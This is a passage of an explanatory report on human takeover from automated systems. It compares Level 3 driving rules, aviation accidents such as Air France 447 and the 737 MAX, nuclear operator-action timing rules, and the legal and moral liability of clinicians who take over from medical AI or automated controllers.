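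None of this is evidence either way on whether people can take over safely at Level 3. S&P Global's analysts describe the early systems as technically sound and attribute their withdrawal to cost, weak demand and narrow operating conditions. We would also learn little about rare failures at speed from a small number of cars in slow traffic and good weather.

Liability did play a part. The manufacturer clearly carries more of the risk at Level 3 than at Level 2, and it can avoid much of that by selling similar technology with an instruction to drivers to keep watching. But S&P Global's statement that the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upwards is too simple. In Britain the insurer pays first, and in Germany the vehicle's keeper is liable to injured people without proof of fault.

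Level 3 laws relieved drivers of supervising the car, which people do badly, but carmakers responded by selling cars that still require it. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, warns regulators not to underestimate the demands on people who have to supervise these systems. China's draft would further widen the legal gap between Level 2 and Level 3, although Chinese regulators are also licensing Level 3 cars and approved the first two models for trials in December 2025. *Benavides* narrows the gap, because it means a carmaker can be made to pay damages when an inattentive driver crashes.

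## How do aviation and nuclear power plan for a human takeover?

Airlines and nuclear plants relied on people to back up automatic control long before carmakers did, and neither industry adopted anything like the Level 3 driver. An airline keeps two trained pilots on watch and holds one of them responsible for the whole flight. Before a nuclear plant can rely on a person to act in an emergency, it has to show that the person will have enough time to do so.

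### The captain stays in command

International aviation rules make the pilot-in-command, normally the captain, responsible for the aircraft whether or not the captain is handling the controls. Switching on the autopilot doesn't change this. The captain therefore has no immunity like that of a British user-in-charge, and there is no transition period after which responsibility returns.

One pilot flies, by hand or through the autopilot, while the other monitors the instruments and the first pilot. Ong and colleagues, some of whom work in flight safety at Lufthansa, describe how airlines try to keep both attentive. At regular intervals pilots record altitude, fuel and time to destination and compare them with the flight plan, so they have a reason to look at the instruments before anything goes wrong. Airlines encourage them to fly by hand when the weather is good and the workload is low.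 The European Union also requires 48 hours in a simulator every three years.

Pilots may use automatic landing only within its operating domain, which includes a maximum crosswind. If they no longer understand what the automation is doing, they must reduce it step by step, or switch it off, until they have control. They don't need a takeover request or proof that the automation is wrong to do this.

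Pilots also tend to have more time to respond than drivers. In an emergency at cruising altitude, pilots usually have minutes, while under Regulation 157 a driver has ten seconds before the car begins to stop.

Planning for a human takeover does not guarantee that anyone will notice a silent failure. In 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 believed that the automatic throttle was holding their speed as they approached San Francisco. They had set it up wrongly, and the aircraft became too slow to fly and crashed. A second pilot adds little protection when both pilots have the same mistaken belief about the automation.

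### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected, and two copilots were flying. The times below are counted from the disconnection and come from the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency.

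| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls lost some of their automatic protections |
| First minute | The pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed |
| 46 s | A stall warning began to sound continuously |
| About 1 min 30 s | The captain returned. The aircraft had already stalled |
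| 1 min 40 s | The warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hit the sea |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the remedy is to lower the nose. The stall warning made this harder to work out because its computer rejected the sensor data whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. Raising the nose reduced the measured speed and silenced the alarm when the stall was at its worst. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed rose, the data became valid again and the alarm came back.

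The blocked probes recovered within about a minute. The crew could have flown through that minute by following the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which is to hold a known pitch and engine power, but they never connected it with what they were seeing. Neither copilot had practised the procedure or manual flying at high altitude, and neither mentioned the stall warning.

The investigators concluded that surprise had played a major part. The industry's safety model relied on crews to steady the aircraft after a sudden fault and then diagnose the problem, but a badly surprised crew may be unable to do either. The BEA's 41 recommendations covered training, simulators, cockpit design and the arrangements for relieving a captain.

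### The French prosecutions

Five of the six events in the BEA's summary of causes concern what the crew did or failed to do, and the other concerns the probes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the crash as an example of a "moral crumple zone", her term for an operator who takes the blame for a failure of the wider system. The criminal courts looked at the two companies instead.

In 2023, a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. Air France was accused of failing to train crews for iced-up probes, and Airbus of failing to warn airlines about them urgently enough. According to Jowhar's *Air France and Airbus acquitted by French court in 2009 Rio-Paris crash*, the judge listed several negligent acts but held that a probable causal link was not enough for a conviction.

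The Paris Court of Appeal reversed this on 21 May 2026. It convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the causal chain in which the pilots acted. On her reasoning, the pilots' mistakes do not break the causal link between the companies' negligence and the deaths.

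The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000, which is equivalent to a few minutes of revenue, according to CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*. Both companies said they would appeal, according to LatestLY's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict*. "Solely" is a strong word for an accident in which a trained crew held a working aircraft in a stall for three minutes, but the court was judging only the two companies, since the pilots had died and were not on trial.

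In a second French case, the failure was harder to see. France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 a Paris court fined the Spanish airline Swiftair €225,000 for involuntary manslaughter over a 2014 crash in the Sahel that killed 116 people. Accident investigators had found that ice blocked pressure sensors on the engines, which led the automatic throttle to supply too little power. The autopilot held the aircraft's height by gradually raising the nose until the aircraft stalled. Bainbridge described this kind of masking, which also hides the slipped sensor in the blood-pressure case.

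### The reaction time in the 737 MAX safety case

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software, called MCAS, that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the nose was too high. MCAS read one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel and then cut power to the motor that moved the tail.

American certification rules require a system to be more reliable the more harm its failure would cause. A "major" failure may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" one may happen no more than about once in a billion, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as only major because it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and respond within about four seconds. That rating helped to justify relying on one sensor.

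Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In the first, on Lion Air Flight 610, the captain countered the flight-control software more than 20 times, but the crew never cut power to the motor that moved the stabilizer on the tail. Before the second crash, Boeing had told airlines that crews should cut the power. The Ethiopian Airlines crew did so, but they couldn't move the stabilizer back by hand at such high speed and switched the motor on again.

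The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested its assumption in a simulator by moving the tail alone. In real flight, a failed sensor also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and triggered alerts about disagreeing speed and altitude readings, a combination Boeing had not simulated. A committee of the House of Representatives found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. The manual for airline pilots did not describe the software.

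Four seconds may be realistic for a pilot who faces one clear symptom and knows its cause. The crews who died faced several alarms at once, and the Lion Air crew did not know the software existed. Boeing later redesigned the software to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the nose rises too high, and the US aviation regulator required simulator training before the aircraft returned to service. The regulator was right to demand the redesign as well as the training, because training alone would have left passengers depending on pilots to react in time.

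### The nuclear test

Nuclear regulators have been more reluctant to accept a reaction time without evidence. *Item B-17*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the question back to 1978, when reactors relied on operators to respond to certain faults and nobody had settled when a machine should respond instead.

The most detailed planning for a human takeover came out of a dispute over fire safety at nuclear plants. After a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant damaged the cables of both main and backup safety equipment, the NRC required plants to separate main and backup cables with distance or fire barriers. In the early 1990s, a widely used barrier material turned out not to withstand fire for as long as it should. Instead of replacing it, some plants planned to send operators to work valves and switches by hand during a fire. In 2002 the NRC told the industry that doing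 this without approval broke the rules.

The NRC then set out how its staff should judge such plans in NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 guide also known as NUREG-1852. It covers only actions taken outside the control room in response to fire. An action is feasible if people can complete it in the time available, and a crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that much. It is reliable if different crews can do it again and again under varying conditions. A plant has to show both:

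time taken in a demonstration + margin ≤ time available

The time available runs from the cue for operators to act until the harm occurs. The time taken includes diagnosing the problem, fetching equipment, travelling, doing the work and checking that it succeeded. The margin covers whatever the demonstration couldn't reproduce, such as smoke, a locked door, or a crew slowed by stress.

Suppose a fire disables the motor on a cooling valve, and someone must open the valve by hand within 36 minutes. The figures in this example are invented.

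| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Diagnose the fault | 6 |
| Collect equipment and walk to the valve | 5 |
| Open it by hand | 7 |
| Confirm that water is flowing | 2 |
| **Total in the demonstration** | **20** |
| Margin for smoke and breathing apparatus | 6 |
| Margin for a stiff handwheel | 3 |
| Margin for a slower crew | 4 |
| **Total with margin** | **33** |

The action passes with three minutes to spare. But if the operator's normal duties might put them on the far side of the plant, five more minutes of walking would bring the total to 38, and the plant could no longer rely on the action. It would have to change the plan, for example by using more people, or protect the equipment another way, such as with a fire barrier and automatic sprinklers.

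The guide also tries to stop plants from making the test too easy. The plant picks the crew at random from a group that isn't limited to people who trained recently, and tools stay where they would be on an ordinary day. Nobody may be assigned to both the valve and the fire brigade at the same time. The plant should not rely on the action until a demonstration has succeeded.

The size of the margin is the weak part. In 2004, after a search found no usable data, the NRC asked six experts to estimate one. They chose a factor of two, so a task that took 15 minutes in a demonstration would need 30 minutes available. The valve in the example would fail that test, because doubling 20 minutes gives 40. The final guide doesn't require the factor of two and lets plants justify their own margins.

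A broader industry standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, has had similar trouble. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, it helps designers decide whether an operator may take a safety action or whether it "must be accomplished by an automatic action". It sets the minimum times that a plant's design must allow for operator actions if the safety analysis is to rely on them. In 1995 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety opposed using the standard to settle the 1978 question, because the technical basis for its times was not available for review. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and track the time an action needs.

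The nuclear margins therefore depend heavily on judgement, but the rule still requires someone to write down the time a person needs and compare it with a real attempt, which would have exposed the four-second assumption in the 737 MAX. In version B of the blood-pressure case, the nurse would fail this test even with no margin added, because the takeover lasted longer than the patient could wait. Version C would fail because the nurse has only weak cues, whereas the guide calls for working instruments that show operators when to act.

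### Who has which duty

| | Aviation | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Person at the controls | The captain commands throughout, and both pilots monitor | Operators follow written procedures that they have practised |
| Employer | The airline trains and tests its crews and follows up incidents | The plant's owner analyses the time, demonstrates the action and provides enough staff |
| Manufacturer | Shows what each failure would do, including how pilots would respond, and warns airlines of known faults | Designs automatic protection where operators would have too little time |
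| Regulator | Certifies the aircraft and sets training requirements | Reviews the analysis and may ask to watch a demonstration |

In both industries, a victim's family does not normally have to prove that a pilot or control-room operator was negligent to receive compensation. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline owes compensation up to a set sum for a passenger's death on an international flight, without proof that anyone was at fault. Nuclear treaties generally make the company that runs the plant the only party liable to the public, even if a supplier made the faulty part. American law has much the same effect through insurance.

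### Reporting mistakes without punishment

Aviation also separates finding the causes of an accident from assigning blame. The BEA states that its investigations aim only to improve safety and that courts and other authorities decide liability separately. American law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in claims for damages.

Aviation and nuclear power also protect people who report errors or safety concerns. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected confidential reports for the US aviation regulator since 1976 and removes the names. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. European law also protects aviation staff who report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. US nuclear plants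 must report certain events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and may not retaliate against workers who raise safety concerns.

Protection makes people more willing to report problems, but someone still has to act on their reports. According to an Associated Press report carried by LatestLY, Airbus had known of problems with this type of airspeed probe since at least 2002, seven years before Flight 447. Reports can also leave out important details. The evening before Lion Air Flight 610, another crew flew the same aircraft, met the same fault and stopped it by cutting power to the motor. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's entry in the maintenance log mentioned neither the shaking control column nor the switches they had used. Engineers released the aircraft to fly, and it crashed the next morning.

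## Who is legally liable today when a clinician takes over too late or not at all?

In most countries, a hospital patient's family can claim compensation only if they show that somebody was negligent or that a product was defective, and that this caused the harm. This is stricter than the rule for airline passengers, whose families can claim without proving that anyone was at fault. After a failed handover, a patient's family could bring four kinds of claim.

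| Claim | What the family must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the clinician | Care below the standard of a reasonable professional, which caused the harm | Other competent clinicians might have done the same |
| Vicarious liability of the employer | The same, and that the clinician was an employee doing their job | It fails if the claim against the clinician fails |
| The hospital's own negligence | Unreasonable staffing, training or procedures, which caused the harm | Most of the evidence is inside the hospital |
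| Product liability of the developer | A defect in the product, which caused the harm | Proving a defect takes technical experts |

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* why families in England usually sue the clinician or the employer. The clinician was the last person to act before the harm, so the family needs less evidence and has a shorter chain of causes to prove. The employer can also afford to pay. Suing the developer means finding out what went wrong inside the software, which is slow and expensive.

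### Proving that a clinician was negligent

An English court will not normally find a doctor negligent for doing something that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. This is the Bolam test, from a 1957 case. Courts also apply it to nurses, judging them by nursing opinion. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords held that the opinion must also have a logical basis. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, points out that this requirement lets a judge reject an outdated professional consensus.

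In England, judges decide these claims. In the United States, a jury usually decides them after hearing experts from both sides. German courts appoint their own expert, whose opinion often determines the outcome, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026).

In *Bolitho*, a nurse twice called a senior doctor to a two-year-old boy who was struggling to breathe. The doctor did not come, and a junior colleague's pager had a flat battery. The boy's heart stopped, he suffered brain damage and he later died. The hospital accepted that the doctor should have come or sent someone, but it still won the case. Only a breathing tube would have saved the boy, and the doctor said she would not have inserted one if she had come. The court accepted expert evidence that this would have been a reasonable decision.

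A family must prove both that the takeover was late and that a prompt one would probably have prevented the harm. In England, "probably" means a chance above 50%. If a prompt takeover would have given the patient a 40% chance of survival, the family gets no damages for the death. Some American states would award part of the damages for the lost chance.

### Mistakes made in an emergency

Courts compare a clinician in an emergency with a reasonable clinician in the same emergency. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, an English appeal case reported in 1987, Lord Justice Mustill said courts should be slow to find negligence when an emergency forces someone to do too many things at once.

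The facts of *Wilsher* resemble those of the slipped sensor. A junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, so the monitor gave a falsely low blood oxygen reading and staff gave the baby too much oxygen. The junior doctor had asked a more senior doctor to check the catheter, but that doctor missed the error on an X-ray. The Court of Appeal held that the junior had done enough by asking for help and that the senior was negligent. In 1988 the House of Lords ordered a new trial on causation, because excess oxygen was only one of several possible causes of the baby's blindness.

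This allowance covers only the response to an emergency. A nurse who ignored an hour of warnings can't use the pressure of the last two minutes as a defense. Some American states protect clinicians further. In Texas and Georgia, for example, many claims about emergency-department care require proof of something worse than ordinary negligence, but those rules often wouldn't cover a fault at night in intensive care.

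### Claims against the hospital

An employer can be vicariously liable even if it did nothing wrong itself, but the family must still prove that an individual was at fault. In the United States, many hospital doctors are independent contractors, which can make this claim harder, though nurses are usually employees.

A hospital can be liable for its own negligence even if the person at the bedside was not at fault. In *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority*, a mother gave birth to twins at a hospital split between two sites, and the second twin waited more than an hour for a suitably experienced doctor. The English Court of Appeal held the health authority liable because its system for summoning doctors was inadequate. A family could make much the same argument against a hospital that relies on a nurse to respond to a machine's alert within two minutes but assigns that nurse two patients.

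Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, describe how a clinic can make its doctors more likely to miss an AI tool's errors. The clinic buys an accurate tool for detecting sepsis and asks its doctors only to review the output. Because reviewing is quicker than a full assessment, it also gives them more patients, which leaves them so little time for each case that they approve almost everything. Giorgetti and colleagues argue that the clinic is partly to blame for a missed error, but they warn that a doctor may still receive more than a fair share of the blame.

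To prove such a claim, a family needs rotas, training records, purchasing decisions and the machine's logs. Berz argues that courts can draw conclusions against a hospital that failed to keep records it should have kept. In *Keefe*, an English case about hearing loss, an employer had failed to take the noise measurements the law required, so the court took a more favourable view of the worker's evidence. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, the court refused to draw such a conclusion from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it.

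Logs would help less with a silent failure. The blood-pressure controller's log would record a steady pressure of 65 but not the sensor's position. It might also record the cuff readings of 55, which would look much more alarming to a lawyer a year later than they did to a nurse that night.

### Claims against the developer

Under product liability, the family must prove that the product was defective, but not that the developer was careless. Lawton and colleagues identify several problems with the British law, which dates from 1987. Software sold without hardware appears not to count as a product. Courts assess whether the product was defective when it was supplied, so later updates may not count. A developer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. The first problem wouldn't affect a blood-pressure controller sold as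 a machine, but the other two might.

An American case shows how hard it can be to prove a defect even when a machine has obviously stopped working. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, a da Vinci surgical robot displayed error messages during a prostate operation. The team could not restart it, so the surgeon finished without it. The patient was left with lasting injuries and sued the manufacturer, but he had no expert to show that the robot was defective or that its failure had caused his injuries. A federal court dismissed the case in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010.

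American law may also block a claim against the developer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route to market, bars most state-law claims about a device's design or warnings. The FDA approved the MiniMed 670G insulin pump this way. Claims about devices cleared as similar to an existing one generally aren't barred. If the family can't sue the developer, they have even more reason to sue the clinician.

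The European Union's new Product Liability Directive addresses many of these problems. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product whether or not it comes with hardware. Developers remain liable for defects in their updates and for failing to supply an update needed for safety. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

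Most importantly for handovers, someone else's mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the patient. If a defective controller and a slow nurse together caused a death, the developer could not reduce the family's compensation by blaming the nurse, though it might try to recover some of the money from the hospital. Controllers placed on the market before the deadline stay under the old rules, so hospitals will use controllers covered by both sets of rules for years.

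### What regulators expect of the person in charge

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act cover human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system safely. Giorgetti and colleagues note that the article gives little detail on how to do this in practice. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

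Neither article will apply to these systems in December 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The Act doesn't set compensation, but Berz notes that breaking a rule meant to protect patients can support a claim for damages in Germany. Once Article 26 applies, a nurse with too many patients could also point to the hospital's duty to provide support.

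In the United States, the FDA decides which software it regulates, and state law mostly determines who pays compensation. Decision-support software can be exempt from FDA regulation if, among other conditions, clinicians can check the basis of its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance to be more lenient towards some software that gives a single recommendation, but it still regulates software for critical, time-sensitive decisions because clinicians are unlikely to have time to check the recommendations. A lawyer defending a nurse over a rushed takeover could use the same reasoning, though it wouldn't bind a court.

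State medical boards license individual doctors. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards advised the boards to hold doctors responsible for how they use AI, and told doctors to be ready to explain why they had followed or rejected an AI's recommendation. The boards don't have to follow the Federation's advice.

British guidance is similar. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, says they remain responsible for the decisions they make when using AI. Lawton and colleagues cite 2022 NHS England guidance under which a health professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. Tying responsibility to decisions works reasonably well for software that recommends a treatment, but badly for a controller, because a nurse who doesn't notice a silent failure never makes a decision about it.

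### Is it negligent to overrule a better machine?

A clinician who takes over from a machine may also do worse than the machine would have. In the trials described earlier, automatic controllers kept blood pressure in range much more of the time than manual dosing did, so a family could argue that a nurse was negligent to switch one off.

Some legal scholars expect courts to require doctors to use a machine once it is clearly better than they are. Iong (2026), in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, describes an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for failing to use AI that would have prevented an error. Berz disagrees that better average performance is enough to create a duty to follow a system. She thinks such a duty could arise only if regulators had approved the system, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care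 Excellence (NICE) had endorsed it, and the clinician could understand why it gave a particular output. Even then, a clinician could depart from it for a good reason.

She argues that a machine that beats the average doctor may not beat the doctor in question. This is a good reason to protect excellent doctors, but it is less convincing for weak ones, because negligence law holds everyone to a common standard and a doctor can't use their own lack of skill as a defence.

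Berz also says that "mere unease" would not justify ignoring a system that met her conditions. That could be a problem when a system fails silently, because unease may be the nurse's only sign that something is wrong. Legally, the nurse is safest checking the sensor before overruling the controller and then recording what they found, and this is probably safest for the patient too.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

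There is very little case law on this, and no published judgment appears to decide whether a clinician took over too late from an AI system. Most malpractice cases settle privately and the rest take years, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge invented cases.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports a 2025 experiment by researchers at Brown University and elsewhere. They gave 652 people a case about a missed brain bleed and 682 people a case about a missed cancer. Each person read one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

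| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed it, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found it, but half of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

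Participants were harsher on the radiologist when the AI had found the abnormality. In the brain-bleed case, they were no longer harsher once they learned how often the AI raised false alerts. Learning this had a much smaller effect in the cancer case, one that could easily be chance with groups of this size. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the lead author, Michael Bernstein, suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right until someone tells them otherwise.

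In 2026, much of the same team tested whether reading a scan twice could reduce a radiologist's liability. They told 282 people about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it. The lower figure is close to the earlier result for a radiologist without AI, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

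The experiment can't show whether the second reading itself mattered or only the radiologist's having formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. Forming an opinion first may also have helped the intensive-care doctors in the London simulation stop unsafe doses, so it could protect both patients and doctors.

The penalty for disagreeing with AI also gives doctors a reason to go along with it. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, told Penn State that patients then face unnecessary tests and anxiety. At a handover, fear of the same penalty could lead a clinician to leave a faulty machine running.

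Tacconelli and colleagues tested a different situation, in which a doctor chose a chemotherapy dose after consulting an AI and the patient was harmed. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor accepted or rejected its advice. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how much they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German doctors |
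|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07* |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

*The paper gives 60.07, which must be a misprint.

In all three groups, doctors got the lowest rating for rejecting advice to give the standard dose. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, accepting it and rejecting it got similar ratings. The American results match those of an earlier experiment with 2,000 adults by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

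Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. The evidence for this is stronger among ordinary Americans than among German doctors. For the German doctors, the true gap between accepting an unusual dose and rejecting it could be as large as two-thirds of a point, almost as large as the gap for the standard dose. These doctors also came from only four university hospitals.

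None of these experiments covers a late takeover or a silent failure. Participants read a short description on their own and judged a deliberate decision, without hearing competing experts or discussing the case with other jurors. The results are also of limited use for predicting English cases, because judges decide them.

### Do clinicians become liability sinks?

Lawton and colleagues argue that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks", people who absorb legal liability for a system's errors while having little control over them. In their account, the software makes a recommendation that the clinician can only accept or replace. The clinician may not know how the software reached its answer or which patients it serves badly, and automation bias makes errors harder to spot. But the clinician is responsible for the final decision and is the easiest person to sue. The purchase contract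 may also prevent the clinician from recovering money from the developer.

Their description of control fits many handovers even better than it fits recommendations. The nurse in version B has less time to think than a doctor considering a recommendation, because the patient is already in collapse at the handover.

It is less clear that the law makes clinicians absorb the liability. If no reasonable nurse would have noticed a fault, the nurse who missed it wasn't negligent. If the family then can't prove a claim against the hospital or the developer, the patient and family bear the loss. Clinicians become liability sinks only if courts, or the lawyers who negotiate settlements, expect more of them than a reasonable person could do.

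The mock-juror studies offer mixed evidence that clinicians act as liability sinks, absorbing blame for the AI's errors. When the AI also missed the brain bleed, half of the participants still found the radiologist at fault, which was not clearly fewer than when there was no AI. But Tacconelli and colleagues found that people mostly judged doctors reasonable for accepting an unusual dose that then harmed the patient. The harsh verdicts on radiologists who contradicted a correct AI are weak evidence on this question, because the AI had made no error in those cases.

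Few clinicians end up "absorbing liability" in the sense of paying compensation themselves. In England, a state scheme covers negligence claims against NHS hospitals, and NHS policy is not to recover the cost from staff. American doctors normally have insurance, either through an employer or through their own policy.

But Lawton and colleagues point out that an employer is vicariously liable only if the clinician is found to be at fault. In the United States, insurers must report malpractice payments made on behalf of an individual clinician to a national data bank, which hospitals check before letting a doctor practise there. Licensing bodies can also investigate the clinician, regardless of who paid. In Britain, these are the General Medical Council for doctors and the Nursing and Midwifery Council for nurses.

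A hospital's settlement with a patient's family may not protect the clinician from discipline or prosecution, as the case of RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, shows. In 2017 she overrode an automated drug cabinet, took out a paralysing drug instead of a sedative and gave it to a patient, who died. The hospital settled with the family, but Vaught lost her licence in 2021, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. She received three years' probation. No AI was involved, and she had missed several clear warnings, which is far worse than missing a weak cue.

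Clinicians also suffer distress after harming a patient. Lawton and colleagues describe depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and suicide among staff involved in such incidents. Some clinicians cope by learning from what went wrong, which is harder if nobody can explain the AI's error. Fear of a lawsuit is common even among those who haven't been sued. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast-imaging specialists named this fear as a source of stress.

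Lawton and colleagues are therefore right that clinicians could be held at fault for errors they could hardly have prevented. There have been too few cases to show how often this happens.

### The blood-pressure case in court

In version A, the controller gave the nurse two minutes' notice. The family could easily prove a breach of duty if the nurse heard the alarm and finished some paperwork first, but few experts would call the delay unreasonable if the nurse was keeping the other patient's airway open. Either way, the family must also show that a faster response would probably have saved the patient, whose pressure was already 50 when the alarm sounded. The family may have a stronger case against the hospital, because it gave the nurse two patients and a machine that requires a response within two minutes. But they would need evidence that this staffing was unreasonable, which is hard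 to find while so few hospitals use such machines.

The family's claim against the nurse is weakest in version B, where the controller gave no notice. On the figures used earlier, the patient could survive for 240 seconds and the takeover took 280. Even a nurse at the bedside would have needed 250 seconds. The nurse's response time therefore made no difference to the outcome, and a claim based on it would fail on causation. A claim that the hospital should have provided a second nurse would fail for the same reason, unless that nurse would have noticed the problem before the alarm.

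The developer is the most promising defendant in version B, because an alarm one minute earlier would have saved the patient. The family could also cite version A, where the controller compares the sensor with the cuff, as evidence that a safer design is possible and that version B's controller was defective. If the case involved a new controller sold in the EU after 9 December 2026, the new presumptions would help the family. In the United States, premarket approval might end the claim before it reached a jury.

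In version C, where the controller failed silently, causation is easier to prove because the fault might have lasted an hour, and checking the sensor early in that hour would probably have saved the patient. The two sides would dispute whether the nurse should have checked. Experts for the hospital would say that cuffs and catheters often disagree by 10 mmHg and that competent nurses usually trust the catheter. The family's lawyers would reply, as *Bolitho* allows, that this practice is illogical because a check takes half a minute and the error can kill.

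That is a strong reply, and a judge could accept it. The family's case would be stronger still if the hospital required staff to check the sensor's height whenever the readings differed, and the nurse had ignored that rule. If the hospital had no such rule, or had let staff switch off the cuff alarm without good reason, the family could claim against the hospital directly. If the court decided that the nurse and the hospital had both acted reasonably, the family would have to prove that the controller was defective to receive any compensation.

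## When is it fair to blame the clinician?

A court compares a nurse with a reasonable nurse and makes no allowance for inexperience. Moral blame depends instead on what this particular nurse could do and know that night. Philosophers usually set two conditions for it, which *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Rudy-Hiller, 2022) calls the control condition and the epistemic condition. In a failed takeover, the control condition requires that the clinician could have acted otherwise, and the epistemic condition requires that they knew or should have known that action was needed.

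Porter and colleagues add that a person is to blame only if they fell short of a moral duty or a standard of care for others. A surgeon whose patient dies in a well-judged operation chose to operate and knew the risk, but deserves no blame.

### How short notice and weak cues affect the two conditions

Clinicians have less control over the outcome when they get little warning. In version B of the blood-pressure case, even a nurse at the bedside would have been too late. So a nurse who stayed seated deserves blame for not responding, but not for the death.

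Weak cues affect what a person knows. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John presses a button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls. On the simplest account, John is to blame only if he knew the button would do that, or if his ignorance was his own fault. The nurse in version C sees a falling dose and does not intervene, believing the patient is getting better.

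### The moral crumple zone

People often blame operators without checking either condition. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because they take the blame and so protect the technology's reputation.

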